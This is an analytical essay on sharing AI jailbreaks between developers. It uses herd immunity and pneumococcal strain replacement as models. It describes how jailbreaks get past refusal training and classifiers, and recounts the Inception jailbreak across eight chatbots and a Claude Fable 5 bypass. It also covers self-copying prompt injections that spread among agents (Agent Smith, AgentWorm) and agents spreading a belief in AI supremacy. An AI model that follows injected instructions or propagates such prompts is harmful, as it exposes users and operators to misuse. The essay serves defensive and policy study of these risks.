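# Sharing jailbreaks between AI developers: herd immunity, pathogen diversity and the range of attackers

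## Jailbreaks, and the proposal to share them

A jailbreak is an input to an AI model, or a way of using one, that gets the model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude will normally refuse a direct request for help with a chemical weapon, but it may answer if the person uses a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), two researchers who test such systems, write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it. But a jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and after one company hears of it, the others may never do so.

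One proposal is for AI developers to share jailbreaks with one another so that all of them can block what one has seen. This has a precedent in public health, where agencies share virus samples so that manufacturers can make vaccines. It is uncertain whether sharing jailbreaks would reduce misuse across all models, because attackers whose jailbreaks are blocked may change technique or move to another model.

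### What a jailbreak gets past

Safeguards are the layers of measures a developer uses against misuse, and the innermost is refusal training. A language model learns from an enormous body of text, some of it about poisons and malware, and developers then train it further to decline harmful requests. The extra training leaves the knowledge in place. A post in the ICLR Blogposts, a series attached to a machine-learning conference, describes a model that starts with hazardous knowledge and the ability to use it, and has refusal added afterwards. A jailbreak therefore only has to get past the refusal, because the model already has the knowledge.

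Developers use classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models, to screen the main model's inputs or outputs. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Widening this safety margin stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, which irritates honest programmers. Developers also monitor usage for patterns of abuse after the event and ban accounts.

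Most of these layers exist only where the developer runs the model itself. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot update or monitor every copy. Downloaded copies include the refusal training but not the classifiers, monitoring or bans, and a fix reaches only those copies whose owners install it. The security vendor F5 pointed out in 2026 that Anthropic had closed a hole in a model that it runs on its own service, while a known jailbreak of an open-weight model still worked.

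### Instances, techniques and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak instance is one exact prompt, while a technique is the method behind many prompts, such as wrapping a request in fiction. How much a developer gains from hearing about a jailbreak depends heavily on whether it can block the technique or only the instance. A filter for one exact prompt is easy to build, but attackers can evade it about as easily by rewording the request. Blocking the technique takes a safeguard that recognises the method in new wordings, and people disagree about how feasible that is. The ICLR Blogposts author is pessimistic because patches leave the underlying weakness in place, so a small change to a patched attack tends to break the updated safeguards. If so, sharing mostly gives each developer a list of prompts that attackers will soon stop using. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful, and point to methods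 that let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only obtains things the classifiers were blocking out of caution, and narrow if it obtains one specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or hacking, though studies differ on how many requests count as "most". Universal jailbreaks worry testers because a serious project takes many questions, and finding a new trick for each one is slow. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), reporting from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, wrote that every frontier model could still be jailbroken. Davies compared a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting accurate harmful information, and distinguished it from getting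 a model to say something toxic once.

Later models have resisted universal jailbreaks better. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, thousands of hours of testing before Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 found no universal jailbreaks. Anthropic also acknowledges in the statement that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks.

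Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that obtain the harmful output. Even a low rate can be dangerous if the attacker is persistent. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The risk therefore depends a good deal on how many attempts the developer allows before closing the account.

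### One jailbreak and eight services

Sharing is meant to improve the process in which someone discovers and reports a jailbreak, one developer fixes it, and the other developers hear of it and fix it too. A jailbreak that its finder named Inception went through part of this process. The finder reported it to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services on which almost identical wording worked: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral.

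CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March, and X, which then ran Grok, on 8 April. It published the finding on 25 April, so most of the companies had fifty days' warning and X had seventeen. The public record contains one reply, from DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural flaw, and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC lists the other six companies as "unknown" and has no entry for Microsoft, which runs Copilot. It also wrote that various vendors had sent statements and altered their services, which is hard to reconcile with its own list. An outsider cannot tell from this record which of the eight services changed, because a company can fix a flaw without telling anyone.

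iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item from December, reports a security researcher's complaint that Anthropic had marked Inception as resolved even though exactly the same prompts still worked on Claude. This is one person's account, reported second-hand. If it is accurate, the fix did not block even the original prompts, let alone other prompts using the same technique.

A fix can also come quickly. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of the report and imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after the model's release, after which Anthropic suspended the model for all users. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and restored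 access on 1 July. The new classifier raised more false alarms on routine coding. Anthropic also found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker blocked by the new classifier could have got the same help from one of those models.

Notifying the other developers is the weak step. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but they require non-disclosure agreements, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether a researcher who has signed one may warn a second company about the same flaw. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received an automated reply. Two other researchers,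 Fire and Rokach, wrote to the leading developers about a universal jailbreak. Futurism reported that some never answered and others said it was outside the scope of their reward schemes. Developers do have their own channel. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, members of the industry body agreed in March 2025 to share information about jailbreaks and other threats.

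### Telling developers and telling everyone

Confidential sharing among developers gives each of them a chance to fix a jailbreak before attackers learn of it. Publication also informs governments, users and small companies that belong to no sharing agreement, and it puts pressure on a developer that has ignored a private report. But attackers can also learn the method and use it on every model that still lacks a fix. In its draft scale for grading the severity of hacking-related jailbreaks, Anthropic gives a technique the full score for "discoverability" if it is already public, and zero if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

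CERT/CC's practice falls in between: it notifies vendors privately first and publishes after a delay. This works tolerably when every vendor can issue a fix within the delay. It suits open-weight models badly, because old copies stay vulnerable for as long as anyone keeps them. Confidential sharing has its own risk, because each new recipient is another place a working jailbreak can leak from.

### The comparison with vaccination

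People who argue for sharing often borrow the language of infectious disease. Some of the terms carry over well and others do not.

| In epidemiology | With jailbreaks | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Host | A deployed model with its safeguards | Fair, though the harm falls on people and not on the model |
| Pathogen | A jailbreak technique | Fair, though a virus has no author trying to improve it |
| Vaccine | A new classifier or further training, built from a shared example | Good |
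| Transmission | Attackers telling one another, or one attacker trying model after model | Unclear |
| Immunity | Safeguards that block the technique | Partial: a model can block most attempts and still fail on some |
| Strain | A variant of the technique | Unclear: nobody has fixed where a rewording ends and a new technique begins |

The analogy with herd immunity runs into trouble over transmission. Infected people infect others, and vaccination protects even the unvaccinated because immune people do not pass the disease on. A jailbroken chatbot does not ordinarily jailbreak other chatbots, although *Agent Smith* (2024) describes an infectious jailbreak that spreads among AI agents as they exchange messages. Otherwise, knowledge of the jailbreak spreads from one attacker to the next. Antipov (2026), in *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник*, reported that cybercriminals had begun testing and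 sharing a way around Claude's restrictions, which a hacker had turned into a commercial service. A fix at Anthropic makes that knowledge less valuable but does not stop anyone from passing it on.

Transmission could instead mean an attacker carrying a prompt from one model to the next. In that case, protecting one model does nothing for unprotected models and may even drive attackers to them. The herd immunity threshold is the share of immune hosts at which an outbreak starts to shrink. Until someone settles which meaning of transmission applies, that threshold has no clear counterpart among AI models.

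### What has to hold for sharing to reduce harm

Without the medical vocabulary, the case for sharing is a chain of four conditions:

1. The jailbreak works on several models.
2. A shared example lets other developers block it and its variants.
3. The attackers they block do not succeed by another route.
4. Those attackers would otherwise have done real harm.

Sharing prevents a harmful attempt only if every condition holds, so moderate doubts about each one compound. Suppose that 60% of harmful attempts use a jailbreak that works on several models, that sharing lets developers block 80% of those, and that half of the blocked attackers fail to find another way. Sharing then prevents 24% of harmful attempts. These numbers are invented, but they are quite favourable to sharing, and most attempts would still go ahead. A 24% fall in attempts could also mean a much larger or smaller fall in harm,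 depending on which attackers gave up.

None of the conditions is safe to assume. Inception worked on eight services, but exact prompts can be specific to one model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 3,212 prompts on twelve models and found that only 151 (4.7%) succeeded at least 90% of the time on every model. Across 20 open-weight models, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that similarity between two models strongly predicted whether a jailbreak for one would work on the other. The non-profit FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that it varied more than a hundredfold, so an attacker stopped by the strongest model could switch to a weaker one.

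No single kind of evidence covers every step from sharing jailbreaks to reducing harm. Laboratory experiments can show whether jailbreaks work across models and whether a few examples are enough to block variants. Tests of deployed models show how weak the alternatives are, but only records of real attackers show whether they switch to those alternatives. Fields that have shared attack data for longer, such as anti-phishing work, offer the best chance of seeing whether harm fell.

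How much sharing jailbreaks helps depends largely on who the attackers are. Some copy a prompt from a forum and may lose interest when it stops working. Others buy access to a jailbreak as a service, which takes no skill, and the seller has a commercial reason to repair the jailbreak each time a developer blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with explosives and planning attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. State teams can employ specialists to find their own jailbreaks and keep them secret, which leaves developers with nothing to share. People who copy prompts are probably the largest group, but stopping all of them could still leave most of the serious harm in place.

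## Herd immunity, and what changes when attackers choose their target

If herd immunity worked for jailbreaks, developers who shared them would also protect the models of developers who took no part. Epidemiologists can calculate how many people need to be immune to stop an outbreak, but some of the assumptions behind that calculation fail when the threat is a person with a goal.

### How many people need to be immune

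The simplest epidemic model sorts people into three groups, the susceptible, the infected and the recovered, and takes its name (SIR) from their initials. Let S be the susceptible share of the population and I the infected share. Everyone else has recovered and is immune. One infected person would infect β people a day if everybody were susceptible, but only a share S of the people they meet can catch the disease, so new infections appear at the rate βSI. Infected people recover at the rate γ, which means that an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. The two shares then change as follows:

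dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

Dividing β by γ gives the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. With R0 in place of β/γ, the second equation becomes dI/dt = γI(R0·S − 1). Infections therefore fall when the susceptible share, S, is below 1/R0. This means the immune share has to exceed 1 − 1/R0, which is the herd immunity threshold.

For a disease with R0 = 3, the herd immunity threshold is two thirds of the population. Each case has enough contact with three people to infect them, but two of the three are immune, so one case leads to only one more. *Herd Immunity* (Fine, Eames and Heymann, 2011) traces the threshold formula to work by Smith in 1970 and Dietz in 1975, and stresses that it assumes people mix at random and receive immunity at random.

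Unvaccinated people benefit well before coverage reaches the threshold, because each additional immune person leaves them fewer chances to be infected. After newer vaccines against pneumococcal and Haemophilus bacteria were introduced, between a third and two thirds of the fall in disease in some populations was among people too old to have received them. Fine and colleagues attribute this to recipients no longer carrying the bacteria in their noses, and so infecting fewer people. A vaccine that prevented illness but left recipients just as infectious would not protect anyone else.

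### Vaccines that work some of the time

If a vaccine has effectiveness E, the share of people who need it rises to (1 − 1/R0)/E. With R0 = 3 and a vaccine that is 80% effective, 83% of people need it. A vaccine less than 67% effective could not stop this disease even if everyone took it.

A vaccine described as "80% effective" can work in two ways. An all-or-nothing vaccine protects 80% of recipients completely and does nothing for the other 20%. A leaky vaccine cuts every recipient's chance of infection at each exposure by 80%. Fine and colleagues give the coverage formula for the all-or-nothing case, and *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity* (Britton, Ball and Trapman, 2020) gives the same formula for the leaky one, so the threshold is identical. The two vaccines differ under repeated exposure. Suppose every exposure is enough to infect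 an unprotected person. After ten exposures, an all-or-nothing vaccine still protects 80% of its recipients, but a leaky one protects only about 11% (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11), because each exposure carries a 20% chance of infection.

Safeguards with the same test score can differ in the same way. Suppose two classifiers each let through 20% of attempts. The first always blocks four techniques out of five and never blocks the fifth, so an attacker who knows only one of the four blocked techniques never succeeds, however many times they try. The second misses one attempt in five whatever the technique, so an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Another developer cannot tell from a single attack success rate which kind of protection a shared jailbreak has produced.

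### Uneven contact

People do not mix at random. Some meet dozens of others a day and some meet almost nobody, and these differences can raise or lower the threshold. Fine and colleagues note that the best-connected groups dominate transmission, which raises R0 and therefore the coverage needed if people are vaccinated at random. But it also makes targeting those groups worthwhile. In their example, each case in a high-risk group infects five others in that group, while each case in a low-risk group infects one other in its own. R0 for the whole population is 5, so random vaccination has to cover 80% of everyone. Vaccinating 80% of the high-risk group alone would also be enough, and if that group made up a tenth of the population, that would be 8% of everyone.

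Some of this targeting happens naturally in an epidemic, because the people with the most contacts tend to catch the disease first and then become immune. Britton and colleagues modelled COVID-19 in a population with six age groups and three levels of social activity. Half the people had a normal number of contacts, a quarter had half as many and a quarter had twice as many. At R0 = 3, the population reached herd immunity after 49.1% had been infected, compared with 66.7% under even mixing. Most of the reduction came from differences in activity, which alone lowered the figure to 52.5%; age differences alone lowered it to 62.5%. Britton and colleagues chose the activity levels arbitrarily and present the result as an illustration.

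Other estimates were much lower. In *Individual variation in susceptibility or exposure to SARS-CoV-2*, Gomes, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) modelled the pandemic in England and Scotland, allowing for differences in how easily people caught the virus. They argued that standard models had overstated the threshold by leaving out such differences. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, an article opposing lockdowns, cites modelled thresholds of 10–25% for R0 = 3 and of 10–20%.

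One good reason to distrust the lowest figures is that people's habits change. Somebody who goes out every night in March may stay at home in June while a neighbour does the opposite, so immunity among March's most sociable people gives less protection by the summer. Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues (2021), in *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic*, describe the effect with a number λ, which is 1 when everyone is alike and higher when people vary. For one common pattern of variation, the herd immunity threshold becomes 1 − R0^(−1/λ). Data from the first American wave suggested a λ of four to five, but they put its long-run value at about two. For R0 = 3, the short-run values give thresholds of 20–24% and the long-run value gives 42%. A first wave could therefore fade at 20% immunity, and people could mistake the lull for herd immunity.

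The Brazilian city of Manaus provides a rough check, because the virus spread there with little to stop it. *Three-quarters attack rate of SARS-CoV-2 in the Brazilian Amazon* (2020) estimated that 76% of residents had been infected by October 2020. That is below the roughly 90% expected with even mixing and no precautions, but it is hard to reconcile with a threshold of 10–20%, even allowing for infections that occur after the epidemic passes its threshold. The numbers are disputed, though. *Modelling of Waning of Immunity and Reinfection Induced Antibody Boosting of SARS-CoV-2* (Wei, Musa and colleagues, 2022) could account for the city's two waves with infection rates of 30% and 40%.

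These lower thresholds all apply to immunity acquired through infection, not to random vaccination. Both kinds of immunity have a rough counterpart in AI. If every developer waits for an attack before fixing anything, the most heavily attacked models are fixed first, much as the most sociable people become immune first. Sharing is closer to vaccination, because it gives a fix to models that nobody has attacked yet. The epidemiology would suggest starting with the models that matter most for transmission, but it is not obvious that any such models exist, because an ordinary jailbroken chatbot transmits nothing to other chatbots.

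### Attackers who look for the unpatched model

The calculation of the herd immunity threshold depends on a virus reaching whoever its host happens to meet, whereas an attacker can search for unprotected AI systems.

Suppose four models are equally useful to attackers, and a jailbreak works on each until its developer fixes it. If three developers have fixed it, an attacker who tries one model at random has a 25% chance of finding the unpatched one. An attacker who tries two different models has a 50% chance, and one who tries all four always succeeds. An attacker who has read on a forum which model still works needs only one try. The table gives the chance of success for each number of fixes.

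| Models with the fix | Attacker tries one model | Attacker tries two | Attacker tries all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Two | 50% | 83% | 100% |
| Three | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Four | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each fix is equally useful against attackers who try one model and give up, but attackers who try all four models are stopped only when all four are fixed. This is close to the reverse of herd immunity, in which the last third of the population can go unvaccinated (at R0 = 3) without causing an outbreak. Fine and colleagues describe "freeloaders", who skip a vaccine because other people's immunity already protects them. A developer that skips a fix isn't protected by its competitors' fixes, and the more competitors have the fix, the more attackers end up on its model. Whether this gives the developer a reason to adopt the fix depends on whether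 misuse harms the developer.

Partial patching also changes which models are attacked. If 200 attackers are split evenly across four models and three of the models are patched, 150 attackers have to move or stop. If they all move, the fourth model has 200 attackers and total misuse has not changed. If half of them stop, the fourth model still goes from 50 attackers to 125, although the total has fallen by more than a third. Partial sharing can therefore reduce misuse overall while increasing it on the models left out. A study of only the patched models would count all 150 attackers as stopped, including those who had moved.

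The example is too pessimistic in treating the four models as equally useful, since an attacker who has to settle for a weaker model may get worse help. Testing deployed models would show how much they differ. The example also allows for all four models to get the fix, which is too optimistic when one of them is an open-weight model. Somebody will probably still have an old copy, which would rule out the bottom row of the table.

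### When a technique spreads from user to user

The analogy with herd immunity may work better if the population is the people who use jailbreaks. Someone who finds a working technique tells others, and those who succeed with it tell more people. People presumably lose interest in sharing a technique once it stops working. If so, each technique has a reproduction number, which is the average number of new successful users that each successful user recruits, and fixes can push that number below one.

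As an illustration, with numbers that don't come from data, suppose each successful user recruits three more when no model has a fix. Developers then fix the models that a share v of users rely on.

If each user sticks to one model, a recruit whose model has the fix tries the technique, fails and tells nobody. Only a share 1 − v of recruits succeed, so the reproduction number is 3(1 − v). This is the vaccination formula, with the same threshold of two thirds. If four models have equal numbers of users and three have the fix, the reproduction number is 0.75. Then 100 users recruit 75, who recruit about 56, and so on until the technique dies out. The unpatched model is indirectly protected, because fewer of its users hear of the technique. If only two models have the fix, the reproduction number is 1.5 and the technique keeps spreading.

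Even a small share of users switching models can change this result. Let s be the share of blocked users who move to an unpatched model, succeed there and go on recruiting. The reproduction number becomes 3(1 − v(1 − s)), the same as for a vaccine with an effectiveness of 1 − s. With three models out of four fixed, the technique dies out only if fewer than one blocked user in nine switches. If 20% switch, the reproduction number is 1.2. If more than a third switch, it stays above one until every model is fixed, and if everyone switches, it stays at three until then. Switching between chatbots takes a minute or two and often costs nothing, so it seems likely that more than one in nine determined users would switch, though perhaps not of the merely curious.

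The calculation also assumes that users of different models mix freely. If people who use the unpatched model mostly talk among themselves, each of them still recruits nearly three others, even when other models are patched. Fine and colleagues describe the same problem in religious communities that refuse vaccines. These communities are a small part of the population, but their members mix mainly with one another, so outbreaks continue among them.

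The weakest assumption in the herd immunity model is that people stop sharing a jailbreak once it no longer works. Forum posts stay up after a fix, and people forward prompts they have never tested. To that extent, a fix resembles a vaccine that prevents illness without reducing infectiousness, and the technique keeps reaching people whose AI models are still vulnerable. Commercial sellers do not fit the herd immunity model at all, because one seller supplies many customers who need not tell anybody. Users may also alter a blocked technique until it works again, which is the problem of strain replacement, so other jailbreaks can remain common even when one technique has a low reproduction number.

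Fixing jailbreaks quickly matters a lot, even where the herd immunity threshold is out of reach. Suppose the number of people using a technique doubles every week. If every developer has a fix after two weeks, four times as many people will be using it as at the start. If the fixes take six weeks, 64 times as many will. Sharing could shorten that delay. This benefit does not depend on users being loyal to one model, but it does require every developer to act.

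### What epidemic models predicted about computer viruses

In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM adapted these epidemic models to computer viruses. Viruses then spread largely through exchanged disks and programs, and most people exchanged them with only a few others. Kephart and White therefore replaced random mixing with a network in which each computer could infect only those it was linked to, and they let users find and remove infections at some rate. Their model also had a threshold. If viruses spread slowly enough compared with the rate of removal, large outbreaks did not occur, so antivirus software could prevent an epidemic without catching every infection.

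In 2001 the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani studied how viruses spread on scale-free networks, where most computers have a few links but a very small number, called hubs, have an enormous number. They found that on a large enough network of this kind the epidemic threshold vanishes, so even a weakly infectious virus can persist.

Hubs have this effect because they are both easy to infect and able to infect many others. Tkachenko and colleagues quote a formula that, when links run both ways, makes the reproduction number proportional to the average of the squared number of links divided by the average number of links. Squaring gives hubs great weight. In a network where one computer is linked to 100 others, which are also linked to each other in pairs, the ratio is about 35. Immunising half the computers at random would be expected to reduce it to about 17. Immunising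 only the hub leaves fifty isolated pairs and a ratio of one.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani showed that on scale-free networks in general, random immunisation barely helps unless it covers almost every computer, but immunising the few best-connected computers, the hubs, can end an epidemic. Developers deciding where to start sharing can't treat the most popular chatbot as a hub in this sense. Patching it removes the largest single group of targets, but attackers can switch to others. The hubs in the spread of techniques are more likely to be busy forums, channels and sellers, which no AI developer can patch. The result applies more directly to AI agents that send messages to one another.

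### Prompts that copy themselves

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by reading email, editing files or messaging other agents. Language models cannot reliably tell their owner's instructions from text written by somebody else, so an agent can end up following instructions in a message it receives. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the instructions include passing the message on, the attack spreads much like an infection. Lee and Tiwari introduced this idea as "prompt infection", according to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025). Cohen and colleagues demonstrated Morris II, a self-copying prompt that moved between email assistants.

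*Agent Smith*, the 2024 study of infectious jailbreaks, supplied an explicit epidemic model. In each round of a simulation, agents met in random pairs, with one asking a question and the other answering. An infected questioner passed the infection to an uninfected partner with probability β, and each infected agent recovered with probability γ. An agent asks the questions only half the time, so the infected share c changes as

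dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The infection dies out if β is no greater than 2γ. Otherwise the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β. Recovered agents have no immunity, which is the main difference from the SIR model.

In *Agent Smith*'s simulations of up to a million agents, which began with a single infected agent, nearly all the agents were infected within 27 to 31 rounds. Population size makes little difference because growth is exponential. By the formula, infecting a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. But every agent ran on the same model, LLaVA-1.5, an early open-weight model that accepts images, so an attack that worked on one agent worked on all of them. *Agent Smith* showed that any defence would succeed if it kept β at or below 2γ, but left open how to build one.

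*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used more capable agents and found more uneven results. It tested whether an idea could spread through persuasion in a team of six coding agents, one of which started out committed to spreading it. Another agent counted as infected only if its own notes clearly advocated the idea by the end. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread on most of the models. A belief in the supremacy of AI over people spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could message only one other, which then had to convince the rest, the idea usually failed to spread past that second agent.

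In a second experiment, the agents met in pairs and afterwards kept only what they had written to their files. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that an idea with a probability p of taking hold at each meeting will tend to spread if every infected agent meets more than 1/p others, or more than five if p is 20%. The reproduction number is p times the number of meetings, so this is the same as saying it must exceed one. Some ideas lasted for ten steps, but many became milder or vaguer because each agent retold them in its own words, and a message could keep spreading after its original content was gone. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues judge the present risk to be real but limited.

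Deliberate attacks on agents' settings have proved harder to stop with a warning. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a self-copying attack on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system with over 40,000 active installations, and ran it on an isolated test network. Across 2,250 trials on five models, the attack succeeded 63% of the time, ranging from 40% on the most resistant model to 84% on the least. The strongest warning they could find in public use only cut the success rate on four of the models from 65% to 37%. By the time the warning mattered, the malicious instructions were often already in the agent's configuration, where they had the same authority as the warning.

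One of the system's built-in controls, restricting which commands an agent could run, stopped the harmful action in every trial but only lowered the rate at which agents passed the infection on from 76% to 70%. Zhang and colleagues call agents that spread the infection without doing harm "asymptomatic carriers", and the control works like a vaccine that prevents illness but not transmission. Another built-in control, running the agent's tools in isolation from the rest of the computer, reduced both the harm and the spread to zero.

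Zhang and colleagues also projected an outbreak among 40,000 agents that each met five others per cycle. If owners cleaned up 5% of infections each cycle, the infected share would level off at 95–97%, depending on the model. If they cleaned up half, it would still reach 37–58%. No such outbreak has happened, and the projection assumes that agents mix at random and all run on equally vulnerable models, which real agents do not. It may understate the spread in one way, because it uses the success rate for the whole attack, including the harmful action. On the most resistant model that rate was 40%, but 55% of attempts passed the infection on.

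In a model of this kind, the share of agents infected at the plateau is roughly the share that would have had to be immune to prevent the outbreak. In the equation from *Agent Smith*, for instance, infections plateau at a share of 1 − 2γ/β, and the spread stops if more than that share of agents is permanently immune. On the AgentWorm figures, with slow clean-up, about 95% of agents would need immunity. That would be hard for developers to achieve by sharing examples of self-copying prompts, but the required share is much lower if owners also clean up quickly or if each agent has fewer contacts. With one contact per cycle and half of the infections cleaned up, the projected outbreak died out without any immunity.

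Herd immunity therefore applies literally to self-copying prompts. The attacker can choose the first agent, but the prompt then spreads to whichever agents the infected ones contact, so a resistant agent protects those it would otherwise have infected. If OpenAI or Anthropic trained its models to resist a prompt that another company had reported, agents running on other companies' models would meet fewer infected agents. This protection depends on how well the models resist the prompt, and it covers only attacks that spread as prompts. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a program that carried its own small language model from machine to machine in a test network, so fixes to the big commercial models would not affect it.

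On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, a model it uses to attack its other models during training, had come up with self-copying prompts in simulated environments, where agents copied them into their own emails and files. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulations and plans to train future models against the behaviour. Such training helps everyone who uses the new models, but isolation is up to whoever runs the agent. Zhang and colleagues looked through the OpenClaw configuration files that people had published on GitHub and found none with isolation switched on.

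## Pathogen diversity and the attack surface: what remains after one jailbreak is blocked

A fix that blocks one jailbreak technique leaves attackers with all the others. Vaccines have the same limitation against a pathogen with many strains, because immunity to one strain may give little protection against the rest. When a vaccine suppresses the strains it covers, others can take their place. Epidemiologists call this strain replacement, and the best-studied case is pneumococcus. Strain replacement has cancelled nearly all of a vaccine's benefit in some cases and none of it in others.

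### Seven strains out of ninety

Pneumococcus lives harmlessly in the noses of many young children and occasionally causes pneumonia, meningitis or blood poisoning. It has more than 90 strains, which differ in the sugary capsule around the cell. The first pneumococcal vaccine for infants, PCV7, covered the seven strains that caused most of the serious disease in the United States at the time. The UK introduced it in September 2006.

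*Effect of Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccination on Serotype-Specific Carriage and Invasive Disease* (Flasche, Van Hoek and colleagues, 2011) compared nose swabs from English families before and after the vaccine was introduced. Among children under five, the share carrying one of the seven vaccine strains fell from 31.9% to 3.6%, but the share carrying some other strain rose from 15.3% to 45.3%. About half the children carried pneumococcus both before the vaccine and two years after its introduction.

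Serious disease still fell. *Herd immunity and serotype replacement 4 years after seven-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccination* (Miller, Andrews and colleagues, 2011) compared cases in England and Wales in 2009–10 with the average for 2000–06. In children under two, disease from the seven strains in the vaccine fell by 98% and disease from other strains rose by 68%, a net fall of 56%. People aged 65 and over had not received the vaccine but benefited from its effect on children. In this group, disease from the seven strains fell by 81% and disease from other strains rose by 48%, a net fall of only 19%.

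Weinberger, Malley and Lipsitch (2011), in *Serotype replacement in disease after pneumococcal vaccination*, found that in many populations new strains almost completely replaced the vaccine strains in carriage but only partly replaced them in disease. They attribute the gap partly to the new strains being less likely to invade the body. Some of it may come from poor measurement. A swab often detects only the dominant strain in a child's nose, so a strain that seemed to arrive after vaccination may have been there all along. Disease surveillance may also have missed some of the replacement.

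In England, hospitals and laboratories were reporting more cases every year before the vaccine. After correcting for that trend, Miller and colleagues found that disease at all ages had fallen by 34%. The uncorrected fall, compared with 2004–06, was 12%. Better detection could easily hide a fall in AI misuse too, because a company that joins a sharing scheme may improve its monitoring at the same time and catch more misuse even if attackers are attempting less.

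An early evaluation can also overstate the lasting benefit. *Neonatal and Infantile Immune Responses to Encapsulated Bacteria and Conjugate Vaccines* reports that serious pneumococcal disease in Alaskan children under two fell by 67% in the first three years, then rose by 82% as other strains spread, which left it 39% below its original level.

Manufacturers responded by adding strains. According to *Global impact of ten-valent and 13-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccines on invasive pneumococcal disease*, the vaccines went from covering seven strains in 2000 to 20 in 2023, and the additions included 7F, 19A and 22F, the main strains that Miller and colleagues had found spreading. Replacement continued, but *Global impact of 10- and 13-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccines on pneumococcal meningitis* reports that six years after countries introduced the 10- or 13-strain version, pneumococcal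 meningitis had fallen by 48–74% in children under five.

A vaccine doesn't always stop the strains it contains, and it can stop some that it doesn't. *Triumph of Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccines* notes that the 13-strain vaccine gave some protection against strain 6C, which it does not contain, because 6C resembles 6A, which it does. But it barely worked against strain 3, which it also contains. Similarly, a developer that receives a shared jailbreak could use it to block related techniques, or could fail to block even that jailbreak.

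Vaccinating against one strain does not always lead others to replace it. Lipsitch, in *Bacterial Vaccines and Serotype Replacement*, noted that no replacement had followed vaccination against Hib, another bacterium that causes meningitis in children. Other strains gain only if the vaccine removes competitors that were holding them back. Jailbreak techniques probably compete in this way, because an attacker needs only one that works and has little reason to try a second until the first fails. A developer that blocks a popular technique should therefore expect more use of techniques that had seemed rare.

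### A formula for what remains

A simple formula combines coverage, effectiveness and replacement:

net reduction = share of attacks covered × effectiveness × (1 − share replaced)

The share covered is the proportion of attacks that use the techniques a fix targets. Effectiveness is the proportion of those attacks that the fix blocks, and the share replaced is the proportion of blocked attacks that succeed by another route. If a fix covers 80% of attacks and blocks 90% of those, but half of the blocked attacks succeed by another route, the net reduction is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 36%. A developer that measured only attacks using the covered techniques would report a 90% reduction.

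The pneumococcal figures fit the same formula. In the table, the share replaced is the rise in cases from other strains divided by the fall in cases from the strains the vaccine covers.

| England | Share covered | Effectiveness | Share replaced | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, children under two | 75% | 98% | 23% | 56% |
| Disease, people of 65 and over | 52% | 81% | 55% | 19% |
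| Carriage, children under five | 66% | 89% | 106% | None |

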